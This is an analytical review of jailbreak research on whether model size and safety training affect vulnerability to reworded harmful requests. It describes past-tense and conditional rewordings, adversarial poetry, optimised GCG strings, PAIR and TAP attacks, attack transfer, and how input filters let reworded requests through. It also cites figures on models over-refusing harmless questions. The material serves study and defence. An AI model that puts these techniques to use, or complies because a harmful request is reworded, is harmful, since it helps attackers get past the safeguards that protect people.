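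Two features of the study weaken this evidence. About 31% of the 0.5B model's replies were neither a clear refusal nor clear compliance, and the judge counted some of them as successes. If all successes of this kind were errors, the success rate would fall to 40% for the 0.5B model and 39% for the 7B model, leaving almost no drop between them. Pal also ran the small models locally in a compressed form and the large ones through online services, so size was not the only difference between them.

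When a comparison uses only one model for each size, a peak or dip may also be partly due to chance. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) compared 150 models with 1 billion parameters each, built from 25 sets of pretraining data and given the same safety training. The choice of data accounted for about half of the variation in how often the models failed to refuse jailbreak prompts, and random differences between training runs accounted for the rest, though these estimates are rough.

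Taking answers from intermediate layers of one model varies capability without a new pretraining run. *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a Llama-3 8B model was less capable when answering from earlier layers, and also harder to jailbreak with GCG, the attack that searches for a string of tokens. A Llama-2 model was also less capable at earlier layers, but almost as easy to jailbreak there as at later ones. The link between capability and vulnerability therefore depends on the model, even when size and training data stay fixed.

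### Larger DeepSeek models and newer GPT models

In *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) found opposite trends in two groups of models. The DeepSeek models had 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and were distilled, meaning they were trained on the outputs of a stronger model. The GPT models were 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The table gives attack success rates for the smallest and largest DeepSeek models and for the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.

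| Attack | DeepSeek 1.5B | DeepSeek 32B | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 34.4% | 40.0% | 22.2% | 20.9% |
| Words drawn in keyboard characters (ArtPrompt) | 32.8% | 45.0% | 32.8% | 23.0% |
| Repeated rewriting by another model (PAIR) | 27.8% | 36.7% | 47.8% | 22.5% |
| Branching search through rewrites (TAP-T) | 36.9% | 52.8% | 63.0% | 55.8% |
| Persuasive rewording (PAP) | 15.9% | 19.4% | 15.2% | 17.0% |

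The 32B DeepSeek model was more vulnerable than the 1.5B model to every attack in the table, but it also answered direct requests more often, so each attack's margin over the direct-request rate is more informative. From the smaller model to the larger, that margin grew from 2.5 to 12.8 points for TAP-T and from −1.6 to +5.0 for ArtPrompt. The ArtPrompt result fits the comprehension argument well, because the model has to recognise a word in a picture made of characters. Persuasive rewording stayed about 20 points below the direct-request rate at both sizes.

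GPT-4 resisted most of the attacks better than GPT-3.5 Turbo. Wu, Li and colleagues credit OpenAI's more extensive safety training and conclude that alignment has to grow with model size. Their results would fit a pattern in which vulnerability rises with capability and then falls as refusals catch up, if GPT-4's refusals had begun to catch up and those of the distilled DeepSeek models had not. The results would fit equally well with a simpler explanation, that resistance depends on safety training and not on capability.

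The exact figures may also be unreliable. On each of the five DeepSeek models, the rates for two different attacks (one that transfers GCG strings from other models, and a version of TAP) are identical to two decimal places, almost certainly because of a copying error.

### Small and large models reading poetry

The poetry study that Hurley reported is the best-known evidence that small models can be safer. In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) wrote 20 harmful requests as poems in English and Italian and tested them on 25 models from nine providers. The poems succeeded 62% of the time. To check that this did not depend on their skill as poets, they had a model turn 1,200 harmful prompts from a standard benchmark into verse. The average success rate rose from 8% in prose to 43% in verse.

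The paper describes a "scale paradox" in which smaller models within a family are more resistant. The table lists the success rates of jailbreaks written in verse for six families, with the smaller or cheaper model first.

| Family | 20 hand-written poems | 1,200 converted prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano → mini → full | 0% → 5% → 10% | 1.5% → 3.7% → 6.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 → Sonnet 4.5 → Opus 4.1 | 10% → 45% → 35% | 0.6% → 9.7% → 5.5% |
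| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite → Flash → Pro | 75% → 90% → 100% | 64.8% → 65.8% → 66.7% |
| gpt-oss 20B → 120B | 65% → 50% | 23.3% → 8.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout → Maverick | 70% → 70% | 49.6% → 43.4% |
| Grok 4 Fast → Grok 4 | 45% → 35% | 35.6% → 34.4% |

Only the GPT-5 models clearly fit the paradox in both tests. The full GPT-5 model's 10% rate on the hand-written poems comes from just two of 20 poems, but the GPT-5 models rank in the same order on the larger set of converted prompts. The Gemini models fit the paradox on the hand-written poems, but their rates barely differ on the converted prompts. Claude Haiku was by far the safest Claude model, although Opus 4.1 is from an older generation than the other two.

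The other three families do not fit the pattern. Bisconti and colleagues write that Grok follows a similar trend to GPT-5, but in their results Grok 4 was more resistant than Grok 4 Fast. The larger gpt-oss model was much safer than the smaller one, but it was also one of the study's three judges, so it helped rate its own answers. The provider mattered far more than size. Every Gemini model gave harmful answers to about two thirds of the converted prompts, while no GPT-5 or Claude model did so for more than a tenth.

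The researchers suggest that small models may resist better either because they cannot interpret the metaphors well enough to recover the harmful request or because they tend to refuse strange inputs. These explanations predict different answers to the harmless example about a baker's oven. A model that missed the metaphor would talk about cakes, whereas a cautious model would decline to answer.

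The study counts both kinds of answer as safe, so its success rates can't distinguish them. If small models mostly refused, as the paper's discussion implies, then caution is the better explanation, and the poetry results do little to support the comprehension argument.

### From disguises to grammar

A model's understanding matters most when the attacker encodes the request. *Jailbreaking Large Language Models in Infinitely Many Ways* (2025) reports that code-like encodings also worked on strong models in early 2025. *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (2024) found that asking for an encoded answer nearly doubled an attack's success in cases where the model had understood the request, but gave no advantage across all cases.

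Stronger models also lose less of their ability when a jailbreak disguises the request. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) applied 28 jailbreaks, most of them encodings, to science questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its normal score, while Claude Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning lost 7.7%, partly because a stronger model could decode messages that Haiku could not. The experiment measured the quality of answers, not how often the models refused.

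Changes of grammar are different because they hide very little. Even a small chat model can understand "How did people repair a bicycle tyre?", so u should be close to 100% at every size that researchers have tested. The comprehension argument therefore gives no reason to expect these attacks to succeed more often on larger models, and any effect of size has to come from refusals.

GPT-4o resisted past-tense questions less well than GPT-3.5 Turbo, but its greater capability doesn't seem to be the reason. Andriushchenko and Flammarion used GPT-3.5 Turbo to write the questions, so it was evidently able to understand them. Its greater resistance needs another explanation, such as a difference in safety training.

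The results for grammatical forms don't peak at the middle size either. In the Gemma-2 family, the gap between commands and the most effective form was narrowest there. Where the gap grew with size, Klerings and colleagues suspected the cause was memorisation, not better comprehension.

A weaker version of the argument could still apply to grammar. A user who asks how people did something in the past may want instructions or history, and a question in the conditional may invite a general discussion. A more capable model might be better at guessing that the user wants usable steps. Small models would then understand every word but give harmless answers because they took the question literally.

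Researchers could check this by sorting the unsuccessful answers at each size into refusals and harmless replies. They could also give the same requests to one family of models in altered grammar, in verse and in code. If comprehension drives the effect, the attacks' success rate should peak at the largest models for code, at smaller models for verse, and at no particular size for altered grammar. None of these studies made that comparison.

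## Do attacks that work on one model work on larger ones?

An attacker can develop a jailbreak on a small open model at little cost, then try it on a large commercial one. The jailbreak transfers if it works on the second model. If larger models resist syntax-level jailbreaks better, those developed on small models should fail more often on larger targets.

An attacker might reuse any of three things, and each could fail for a different reason:

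- A fixed text, such as a string of characters optimised on one model, exploits how that model reacts to particular tokens. It may fail on any other model, whatever its size.
- A rule for rewording, such as putting requests in the past tense, exploits a gap in refusal training. It should keep working on larger models for as long as they have the same gap.
- A weaker model can write and revise attacks on a stronger one. The stronger model may recognise its tactics.

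### Optimised strings

Early tests suggested that optimised strings transfer well to other models. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) cites results for strings that researchers made with GCG on two open models, Vicuna and Guanaco. The strings worked more than 85% of the time on GPT-3.5 and more than 45% on GPT-4 and Claude-1.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion later tried strings optimised on Vicuna, one for each harmful request. The table compares the strings' success rates with those of past-tense questions, with Llama-3 70B judging both.

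| Attack | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Strings optimised on Vicuna | 47% | 1% |
| Past-tense questions | 47% | 65% |

The two attacks did equally well on the older model but were 64 points apart on the newer one. Model size probably doesn't explain why the strings failed. GCG had been public since 2023, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion think developers had patched later models against this known attack, though the models remained vulnerable to new ones. GPT-4 was also a large model, and the earlier strings had worked on it almost half the time.

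If an attack string fails on a new model, that is also only weak evidence that the model is robust, because the attacker can optimise another string. *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (2025) describes a method that optimises strings for each model, and it eventually succeeded on every prompt with all 40 models. The median number of rounds was below ten for 31 of the models, but the hardest prompt took between 6 and 926 rounds, depending on the model. Within a model family, parameter count was a poor predictor of the effort required.

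Researchers only partly understand why some strings transfer. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025), attacks on a language model's internal representations jailbroke that model but failed on others. The paper attributes this to models sharing the same kinds of input but having different internal representations. Optimised strings are an intermediate case, because the attacker sends ordinary input but uses one model's internals to choose it. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that these strings often work on models they were not optimised for, so the 1% rate on GPT-4o is not a general rule.

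### Rules for rewording

Andriushchenko and Flammarion call the past-tense attack "universal and transferable" because it worked on models that different developers trained independently. It raised the success rate on all eight models in their main test and on two OpenAI reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview. On GPT-4o, it also succeeded on all 50 requests they took from another benchmark, AdvBench, with up to 100 attempts per request. The conditional also transferred widely in the study by Klerings and colleagues, where it was the most effective form on all sixteen models.

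There is much less evidence that borrowed sentence patterns transfer. Shaib and colleagues took a pattern from OLMo-2's training data and tried it on GPT-4o-mini, but only with a fairly harmless request about failing an interview.

An attack based on a grammatical rule may transfer between models because developers post-train their models on similar material. If their refusal examples all omit the same grammatical forms, many models will share the weakness, even if their internal workings differ.

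Klerings and colleagues tested this explanation most directly by fine-tuning the base version of Llama-3.1 8B three times, using a tenth of Tulu-3's fine-tuning data. One run had no safety examples. In the other two, safety examples made up about 1% of the data, all phrased as commands in one run and in varied grammatical forms in the other. The table gives the share of harmful requests that succeeded at least once in ten attempts.

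| Form of the request | No safety examples | Safety examples as commands | Safety examples in varied forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imperative | 38% | 0% | 23% |
| Declarative | 27% | 5% | 7% |
| Conditional | 90% | 85% | 8% |
| Nominalised | 68% | 56% | 10% |
| Interrogative, present tense | 69% | 38% | 10% |
| Interrogative, past tense | 86% | 58% | 10% |
| Interrogative, future tense | 76% | 40% | 11% |
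| Interrogative, passive voice | 76% | 49% | 13% |

The conditional succeeded 85% of the time on the model trained with commands but only 8% of the time on the model trained with varied forms, even though both had the same size and pretraining. This is good evidence that transfer depends on the refusal data. These figures appear in the paper's introduction as worst-case success rates, but after training on varied forms, the most successful attack was a plain command, at 23%.

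In the run without safety examples, conditional requests succeeded 90% of the time and commands 38%, so a shortage of conditional refusals cannot be the only cause of the difference. Some of it must come from pretraining or from the ordinary instruction data. Developers use similar material at those stages too, which could help a rule transfer between models.

Angell and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, offer a rival explanation. They tested 33 jailbreaks on 20 open models and found that two things made transfer more likely: a high success rate on the original model, and similarity in how the two models represented harmless prompts.

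Angell and colleagues tested whether similarity causes transfer by training one model (the student) on another's answers to harmless prompts and on the student's own refusals of harmful ones. In one pair, the similarity score rose from 0.28 to 0.42. Across the three pairs, jailbreaks developed on the student worked more often on the model it had learned from after this training. They conclude that transferable jailbreaks exploit shared representations, not just flaws in safety training. This may be why attack strings developed on Vicuna worked so well on GPT-3.5, since Vicuna's developers had trained it on conversations with ChatGPT.

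The explanations overlap, because similar training data can produce similar representations, but they predict different results for the retraining experiment. Changing 1% of the fine-tuning data made the conditional attack fail, although it probably had little effect on how the model represented harmless prompts. For changes of grammar, this result favours the explanation based on refusal data, but Klerings and colleagues did not measure how similar the retrained models were.

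Both explanations predict that rewording rules will transfer between sizes within a family, because the models usually share much of their training data and the attack uses ordinary language. Angell and colleagues found that prompts asking a model to adopt a persona, which also use ordinary language, transferred far more often than ciphers.

### Weaker models attacking stronger ones

*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) studied attacks devised by models. The researchers removed the safety training from 22 open models and used them to attack 29 targets, in more than 600 pairings. The attackers used up to four methods, including repeated rewriting (PAIR) and gradual conversation (Crescendo). Each attacker had up to 25 attempts at each of 50 harmful requests, and the researchers kept the result of its most successful method.

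More capable attackers did better on average, and more capable targets were usually harder to jailbreak. Success declined gradually as a target's capability approached that of the strongest attacker, then fell sharply once the target was more capable. The researchers fitted a curve for each target:

ASR = 1 / (1 + e^−(kδ + b))

δ = ln(a / (1 − a)) − ln(t / (1 − t))

Here a and t are the attacker's and target's scores on MMLU-Pro, a demanding test of knowledge and reasoning, and δ is the capability gap, which is negative when the target is more capable. The value of k determines how quickly the success rate falls as the target becomes more capable than the attacker, and b determines the success rate when the two are equally capable.

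For example, the 0.5B Qwen2.5 model scores 0.15 as an attacker, and the 72B model scores 0.63 as a target. In log-odds, the gap δ between these scores is −1.735 − 0.532 = −2.267. For this target, k is 2.05 and b is 2.83, so kδ + b is about −1.82, and the predicted success rate is 1 / (1 + e^1.82), or 14%.

The same calculation for other Qwen2.5 pairs gives the rates below. They come from the fitted curves, so the measured rates may differ.

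| Attacker | Target: 0.5B | Target: 7B | Target: 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 77% | 38% | 14% |
| 7B | 95% | 95% | 80% |
| 72B | 97% | 99% | 94% |

Larger targets are much safer against the weakest attacker. But the 7B attacker has a predicted success rate of 80% against a model ten times its size, and the 72B attacker succeeds against all three targets almost every time. The predicted rate against the 72B target falls to 50% only when the attacker's score drops to about 0.30, less than half the target's score.

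The curves explain about 80% of the variation in success rates for most Qwen2.5 targets, but only about 30% for two of the strongest targets, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Success rates also depend on more than capability. When the attacker and target are equally capable, the predicted success rate is 94% for Qwen2.5 7B but only 2% for Llama-2 7B, one of four early Llama models that were unusually hard to jailbreak.

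*Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents* is consistent with the finding that stronger attackers do better. It reports an overall success rate of 97.14% for reasoning models that planned and carried out jailbreaks without supervision.

### Whether a rewording rule needs a capable attacker

Panfilov and colleagues expect human testers to become less effective as models overtake them in capability. This may not hold for known rewording rules, because applying one takes very little skill. Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw little value in using a more advanced model than GPT-3.5 Turbo to write their past-tense questions. Those questions worked better on GPT-4o than on GPT-3.5 Turbo, although the capability-gap curve would normally predict less success against the more capable target. The two models also differ in training.

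A rule may be harder to discover than to use. Panfilov and colleagues note that automated attacks do not naturally produce past-tense framing, but that it shows "strong transfer across models once discovered". Capable attackers could therefore matter mainly because they find new rules, which much weaker attackers can then use.

A more capable target might still be better at resisting a known rule if it generalised better from its refusal examples. The capability-gap study can't isolate this effect, because the attackers wrote new prompts for each target and often adapted them to its answers. A fall in attack success could mean that the target resisted the same tactics better or that the attacker wrote worse prompts.

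### Fixed wordings across many sizes

To isolate the effect of size, researchers would need to send one fixed set of rewordings to models of many sizes trained with the same recipe. Klerings and colleagues came closest by sending the same eight wordings of each request to all sixteen of their models, but they tested only two sizes per family, and some pairs also differed in version. Howe and colleagues tested ten sizes of Pythia trained on the same text, but they optimised strings separately for each model and mostly measured classification errors.

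A better experiment would combine the two designs. Researchers could give every Pythia size the same instruction and refusal training, then send each model identical harmful requests in all eight forms. A success rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points with 100 requests and about 3 points with 1,000. Several training runs at each size would help separate the effect of size from chance.

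The researchers could also measure transfer directly:

transfer = requests that succeed on both models / requests that succeed on the smaller model

If 60 conditional requests succeeded on the smaller model and 45 of those also succeeded on the larger one, the transfer rate would be 75%. That rate needs to be compared with the share of all conditional requests that succeed on the larger model. If that share were also 75%, success on the smaller model would not make success on the larger one any more likely.

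If size does not help, the gap between commands and other forms should stay about the same as models grow, and most rewordings that work on small models should also work on larger ones. If larger models generalise better from refusals, the gap should narrow and fewer of these rewordings should work on them. If capability makes models easier to trick, some rewordings that drew harmless or confused answers from the small models should draw harmful ones from larger models.

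## Do the newest frontier models still fail on reworded requests?

Most experiments on grammar use open models that are small by commercial standards. Fewer test frontier models, the most capable of their time, which developers replace every few months. The published tests of these models begin in 2024, when changing a request's tense was still enough to get harmful answers from OpenAI's best models.

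### OpenAI's first reasoning models

OpenAI released o1-mini and o1-preview in September 2024, after training them to reason about its usage policies. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested both with the same 100 requests they had used on other models, trying each request up to twenty times per model. The table shows the success rates, as judged by GPT-4.

| Model | Direct request | Past tense | Future tense |
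|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 3% | 84% | 45% |
| o1-preview | 2% | 78% | 56% |

By this measure, the two models were almost as easy to jailbreak as GPT-4o, at 88%. With the Llama-3 70B judge, both scored 50%, compared with 65% for GPT-4o, so they may be somewhat more resistant.

Many of the successes were also less useful to an attacker. For example, a model asked for a harmful article might give general advice on how to write one. According to summaries of their reasoning, the models often recognized that the request could be harmful, but treated it as a question about history and answered anyway. Andriushchenko and Flammarion conclude that reasoning made the answers less informative without making refusals much more common.

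*LJ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of requests about crimes under US law, also includes past-tense rewording, but the newest models it covers are o1 and o3-mini.

### GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5

In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (December 2025), Said and Sani tested three models that were new at the time. They took 60 harmful requests and wrote each in English and Hausa, a West African language, using four time frames: present, past, future, and a mixture of past and future. Each model received all 480 prompts. The table gives the percentage of answers that the judge considered safe.

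| Model | Language | Present | Past | Future | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | English | 61.7 | 16.7 | 63.3 | 40.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | Hausa | 30.0 | 15.0 | 56.7 | 21.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | English | 26.7 | 8.3 | 41.7 | 25.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Hausa | 33.3 | 16.7 | 48.3 | 13.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | English | 40.0 | 15.0 | 56.7 | 36.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Hausa | 48.3 | 21.7 | 76.7 | 31.7 |
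| All three | Both | 40.0 | 15.6 | 57.2 | 28.1 |

The paper gives several figures for the effect of the past tense because it combines these results in different ways. GPT-5.1's combined figure for English and Hausa fell from 45.8% to 15.8%. The average for all three models fell from 40.0% to 15.6%. GPT-5.1 had the largest fall in a single language, from 61.7% to 16.7% in English.

The past framing lowered the share of safe answers for every model in both English and Hausa. Said and Sani argue that Hausa and the past tense made each other's effects worse on GPT-5.1. But with past framing, the model gave only one more unsafe answer in Hausa than in English.

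The study is better evidence about historical framing than about grammar, because its prompts did not isolate tense. If the bicycle example followed the pattern of the study's sample past-tense prompt, it would read "5 years ago how do people repair a bicycle tyre". The time phrase refers to the past, but the verb is still in the present tense. The prompt also introduces other people who carry out the action, whereas the direct version would be "How to repair a bicycle tyre".

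The future framing made answers safer than direct requests did, whereas in the original past-tense study it made most models much easier to jailbreak. Said and Sani attribute the safer answers to cautious refusals. The models may also have answered questions about what people will do in ten years with vague predictions, which would count as safe too.

### Why the baseline was so low

The three models gave unsafe answers to 60% of direct requests. Framing the requests in the past raised that to 84.4%, so the framing accounts for only about 24 points of the paper's reported attack success rate.

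A 60% failure rate is hard to reconcile with the developers' own tests. *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card Alignment and Safety*, a review on the forum LessWrong, reports that Opus 4.5 gave harmless responses to 99.78% of the harmful requests in Anthropic's standard test. In Said and Sani's study, the model gave safe answers to only 40% of direct requests in English and 48% in Hausa.

The choice of requests probably explains part of the difference. Said and Sani based theirs on threats in Nigeria, including local fraud schemes, cheating in exams and tampering with electricity meters. A developer may allow general answers on some of these topics. But this can't be the whole explanation, because only 35% of answers were safe across all time frames in the category that included home-made firearms.

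The definition of an unsafe answer was also broad. The judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, followed a strict rubric and marked some answers unsafe even though they began with a refusal or left out key details. Two human experts checked 270 answers, and their verdict matched the judge's on 234. In 26 of the other 36, the humans saw harm that the judge had missed. The low baseline is therefore unlikely to result from the judge being harsher than people applying the same standard.

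As a judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash may have been biased towards Gemini 3 Pro, another Gemini model. In a check of 150 answers, Gemini 2.5 Flash rated 26% of Gemini 3 Pro's answers as safe, while GPT-4o rated 18% as safe. The two judges agreed on the rate for Claude.

All three models gave unsafe answers to the same 200 of the 480 prompts. If their failures had been independent, they would have shared about 129. The overlap could mean that the developers' refusal data has the same gaps, or that all three developers consider some of these requests acceptable.

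### A historical framing and the GPT-5 family

In July 2026, *Retroactive Chain-of-Thought (RETROCOT)* (Hajizadeh, 2026) reported a much more favourable result for newer models. Its historical framing changes a request's apparent purpose as well as its wording, so the framing goes well beyond syntax. Hajizadeh tried it once on each of 50 AdvBench requests. An answer counted as harmful only if both judges, GPT-4o and a DeepSeek model, gave it at least 4 out of 5.

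| Model | Direct request | Past-tense question | Historical framing | Framing plus a follow-up message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 20% | 58% | 94% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 4% | 22% | 52% | 92% |
| GPT-5-mini | Not reported | Not reported | 0% | 52% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Not reported | Not reported | 0% | 48% |

The framing worked on 52% of requests with GPT-4o-mini and on none with GPT-5-mini. Both are small members of their families, so model size does not explain the improvement. The framing had no successes in 50 attempts on either newer model, so its true success rate on each is probably below about 7%.

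Hajizadeh's explanation is that the newer models had learned to refuse this particular framing. Their refusals described it as an indirect attempt to get harmful content, while the GPT-4o models' refusals mentioned only the harmful content. But the newer models might also have worked out the request's purpose by reasoning. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini in August 2025, almost a year before the study, so it can hardly have trained that model on Hajizadeh's prompts, though it may have used similar ones.

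The success of the follow-up message favours Hajizadeh's explanation, because a model that had learned to recognise the purpose of such requests in general should have resisted it too. However, the newer models only had to improve a harmful answer that GPT-4o had already given, which Hajizadeh acknowledges may have inflated the success rates. In a smaller test of 20 requests, a milder version of the message succeeded on 20% with GPT-5-mini and 30% with GPT-5.4-mini.

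Hajizadeh reports results for plain past-tense questions only on the GPT-4o models, so the study does not show whether the GPT-5 family has become more resistant to a change of tense. The 20% rate on GPT-4o is well below Andriushchenko and Flammarion's 57% on the first attempt. The two studies used different requests, and Hajizadeh used a stricter rule that requires both judges to agree.

### How both studies can be right

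GPT-5.1 gave unsafe answers to 83% of English requests with a past framing, while GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.4-mini gave no harmful answers to requests with Hajizadeh's historical framing. These results don't contradict each other, because the studies tested different models and used different requests, wordings and standards of harm.

AdvBench has been public since 2023, and developers may well have trained their models on its requests or similar ones. They are less likely to have trained them on requests about the Nigerian fraud schemes that Said and Sani wrote about. An elaborate framing may also be easier to recognise as a jailbreak than a short phrase such as "5 years ago".

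Another possible reason comes from the threshold model of refusal (refuse if H + G > T). Most AdvBench requests are plainly harmful, so H, the evidence of harm, should be high enough to trigger a refusal under many wordings. Many of Said and Sani's requests must have been near the threshold, since the models often answered them even when asked directly. A small change in wording would then change many of the decisions.

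Researchers could test these explanations by giving GPT-5.1 the AdvBench requests as plain past-tense questions and using the same judges for both sets of requests.

### Other rewordings in 2026

Rewording still overcame many refusals in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (September 2026), a study of political requests. When models had refused a request in English, an adversarial paraphrase got them to comply 74.5% of the time. How often a model refused direct requests had almost no relationship to how well it resisted paraphrases. Several Chinese models refused many direct requests but complied easily with paraphrased ones, and only Claude and Gemini both refused many direct requests and resisted paraphrases. The paraphrases could change more than grammar, and refusing a political request is not always a safety measure.

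*ADVERSA* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 against an attacker model that could reframe its requests over several turns. The attacker jailbroke Claude in two of five conversations, and Gemini and GPT-5.2 in one each. The same academic framing worked on Claude and Gemini on the first attempt. Five conversations per model are too few to rank them, especially because the attacker refused to continue on three turns against Gemini.

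The weakness may extend to image generators. Mukhopadhyay (2026) reports in *PAST2HARM* that repeated past-tense rewording worked on Google's and OpenAI's systems, although the paper's success rates are inconsistent.

No known public test changes only the grammar of harmful requests to frontier models from late 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1. A system card (a developer's report on how it tested a model) or a government evaluation may include one. The August 2026 study by Klerings and colleagues used only open models.

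### What developers report about refusals

The closest published results for a late-2026 model come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI had attacker models write jailbreak prompts and sent them to its own models without the filters it uses in its products. The table gives the percentage of attacks each model resisted.

| Type of request | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
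|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 11.5 | 5.8 | 73.8 | 85.8 | 97.3 |
| Biology, severe | 12.1 | 10.3 | 73.0 | 81.3 | 98.2 |
| Violence, moderate | 22.3 | 21.6 | 77.0 | 89.5 | 94.7 |
| Violence, severe | 38.0 | 48.3 | 89.3 | 90.5 | 98.3 |
| Cybersecurity | 57.0 | 59.0 | 87.5 | 79.8 | 91.5 |

The improvement from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6 is very large, but the test exaggerates it. The attackers were told to jailbreak earlier GPT models, so those models were bound to do badly. The test also drew half of its prompts from an attacker that OpenAI had used to produce training data. But the other half came from an attacker OpenAI had kept out of training, and GPT-6 Astra scored too high overall to have resisted only the first.

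Even GPT-6 Luna, the cheapest model in the new family, resisted far more attacks than GPT-5.6 Sol. As in Hajizadeh's results, the newer generation was much more resistant without being obviously larger. OpenAI notes that some of Luna's higher scores may reflect a tendency to refuse legitimate requests as well.

These scores do not show how GPT-6 models respond to a change of grammar, because the attackers could also use other tactics. A model could resist 97% of elaborate jailbreaks and still answer a harmful request phrased in the conditional if it was trained mainly on the elaborate ones.

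Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes nearly 1,000 automated conversations in which Anthropic had a simulated user pursue a harmful goal over several turns. In one, the user asked for help with fake social media accounts, then reworded the request in academic language. Opus 4.6 replied, "This is the same request rephrased a third time", and refused.

In that conversation, the model could compare the new wording with the earlier ones, which it can't do when someone sends a reworded request in a new conversation. The card also notes that Opus 4.6 tends to take factual, technical questions at face value, which could make it more vulnerable to a harmful request phrased as a neutral question.

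Anthropic also measured the opposite error, which is refusing harmless questions that look suspicious. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 8.50% of them, Haiku 4.5 refused 6.01%, Opus 4.5 refused 0.83% and Opus 4.6 refused 0.04%. Anthropic says Sonnet 4.5 often treated long justifications as suspicious, whereas Opus 4.6 focused on the information requested. This suggests that the wording around a harmless question affected Opus 4.6 less, but it does not show that the model would recognise a harmful request in innocent wording.

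### Filters around the model

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes two layers of protection beyond the model's trained refusals: classifiers that check for misuse, and later detection of harmful activity.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that OpenAI's input filters for the o1 models blocked an average of 78% of present-tense requests but only 27% of past-tense ones. This is rare evidence of how grammar affects such filters, and it shows that they had a similar weakness to the models behind them. Blocking about a quarter of past-tense rewordings does little to stop an attacker who can try twenty of them. The filters also contributed to the very low success rates for direct requests, because most of those requests never reached the model.

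For GPT-5.6, OpenAI added activation classifiers, which read the model's internal state, to detect misuse in cybersecurity. If a model still represents a request as harmful after its grammar changes, as Klerings and colleagues argue, such a classifier might catch reworded requests that the model fails to refuse. OpenAI has not published results that test this.

Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 share one underlying model, but Fable has classifiers on top, according to another LessWrong review, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*. The classifiers on the earlier Fable 5 flag requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, copying the model's abilities and building advanced AI, according to *Behold Mythos!*, a report from DeepLearning.AI. Fable 5 can then refuse the request or pass it to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. An outside tester could therefore be measuring a classifier or a different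 model.

In its system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports that the standing safety instructions on claude.ai improved the model's handling of harmful requests, compared with API access without such instructions.

External tests of a complete system can show how much protection users encounter, but not which layer provides it. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards active. The system refused 82.9% of the requests SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while the share of harmless requests it allowed fell from 99% to 95.3%. Four private companies also looked for jailbreaks in the protected system and found none that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI's own automated search found new jailbreaks that produced help with software exploits, and the company then added more protections.

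Filters also protect some subjects more than others. The topics listed for Fable 5 do not include fraud, an area where past-tense requests almost always succeeded on 2024 models. The model's own refusal training probably matters more for reworded requests about fraud.

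## Is the difference due to size or to safety training?

Some newer small models resist jailbreaks that worked on older models of similar size, so size cannot be the only cause. Safety training is the most likely other cause, but comparing released models cannot separate its effect from that of size. Developers may do more safety work on their larger models, which are more capable and could do more harm. The models also differ in release date and training data.

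*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) compares two methods of safety training in a controlled experiment. The researchers trained two models with the same architecture, pretraining data and other post-training, and changed only the safety method. They also compared OpenAI's o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, but acknowledge that those two differ in architecture, data and capability as well. A clean test of size would need similar controls, with safety training held constant across models of different sizes.

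The invented figures below show how a comparison can go wrong. Each cell gives a model's size and its attack success rate.

| Developer (invented) | Safety training | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Little | 1B: 60% | 3B: 60% |
| B | Moderate | 7B: 40% | 13B: 40% |
| C | Extensive | 30B: 20% | 70B: 20% |

Across all six models, the rank correlation between size and attack success is −0.96, which makes size look extremely protective. Within each developer's pair, size makes no difference at all. The same problem in symbols is

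ASR = a + b × log N + c × S

where N is the number of parameters, S is the amount of safety training, and b and c are their separate effects. If S rises by d on average for each unit of log N, a study that ignores S will measure the effect of size as b + c × d. In the table b is zero, and the whole apparent effect comes from c × d. The error can also run the other way. If a developer gives its larger model less safety training, a real benefit from size may disappear from the results.

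Comparing models within a family reduces this problem. Pal cites HarmBench, a jailbreak benchmark, which found no link between size and robustness within model families at sizes from 7B to 70B parameters. But Wang and colleagues caution that models in the same family often differ in undisclosed details of architecture, pretraining data and safety training.

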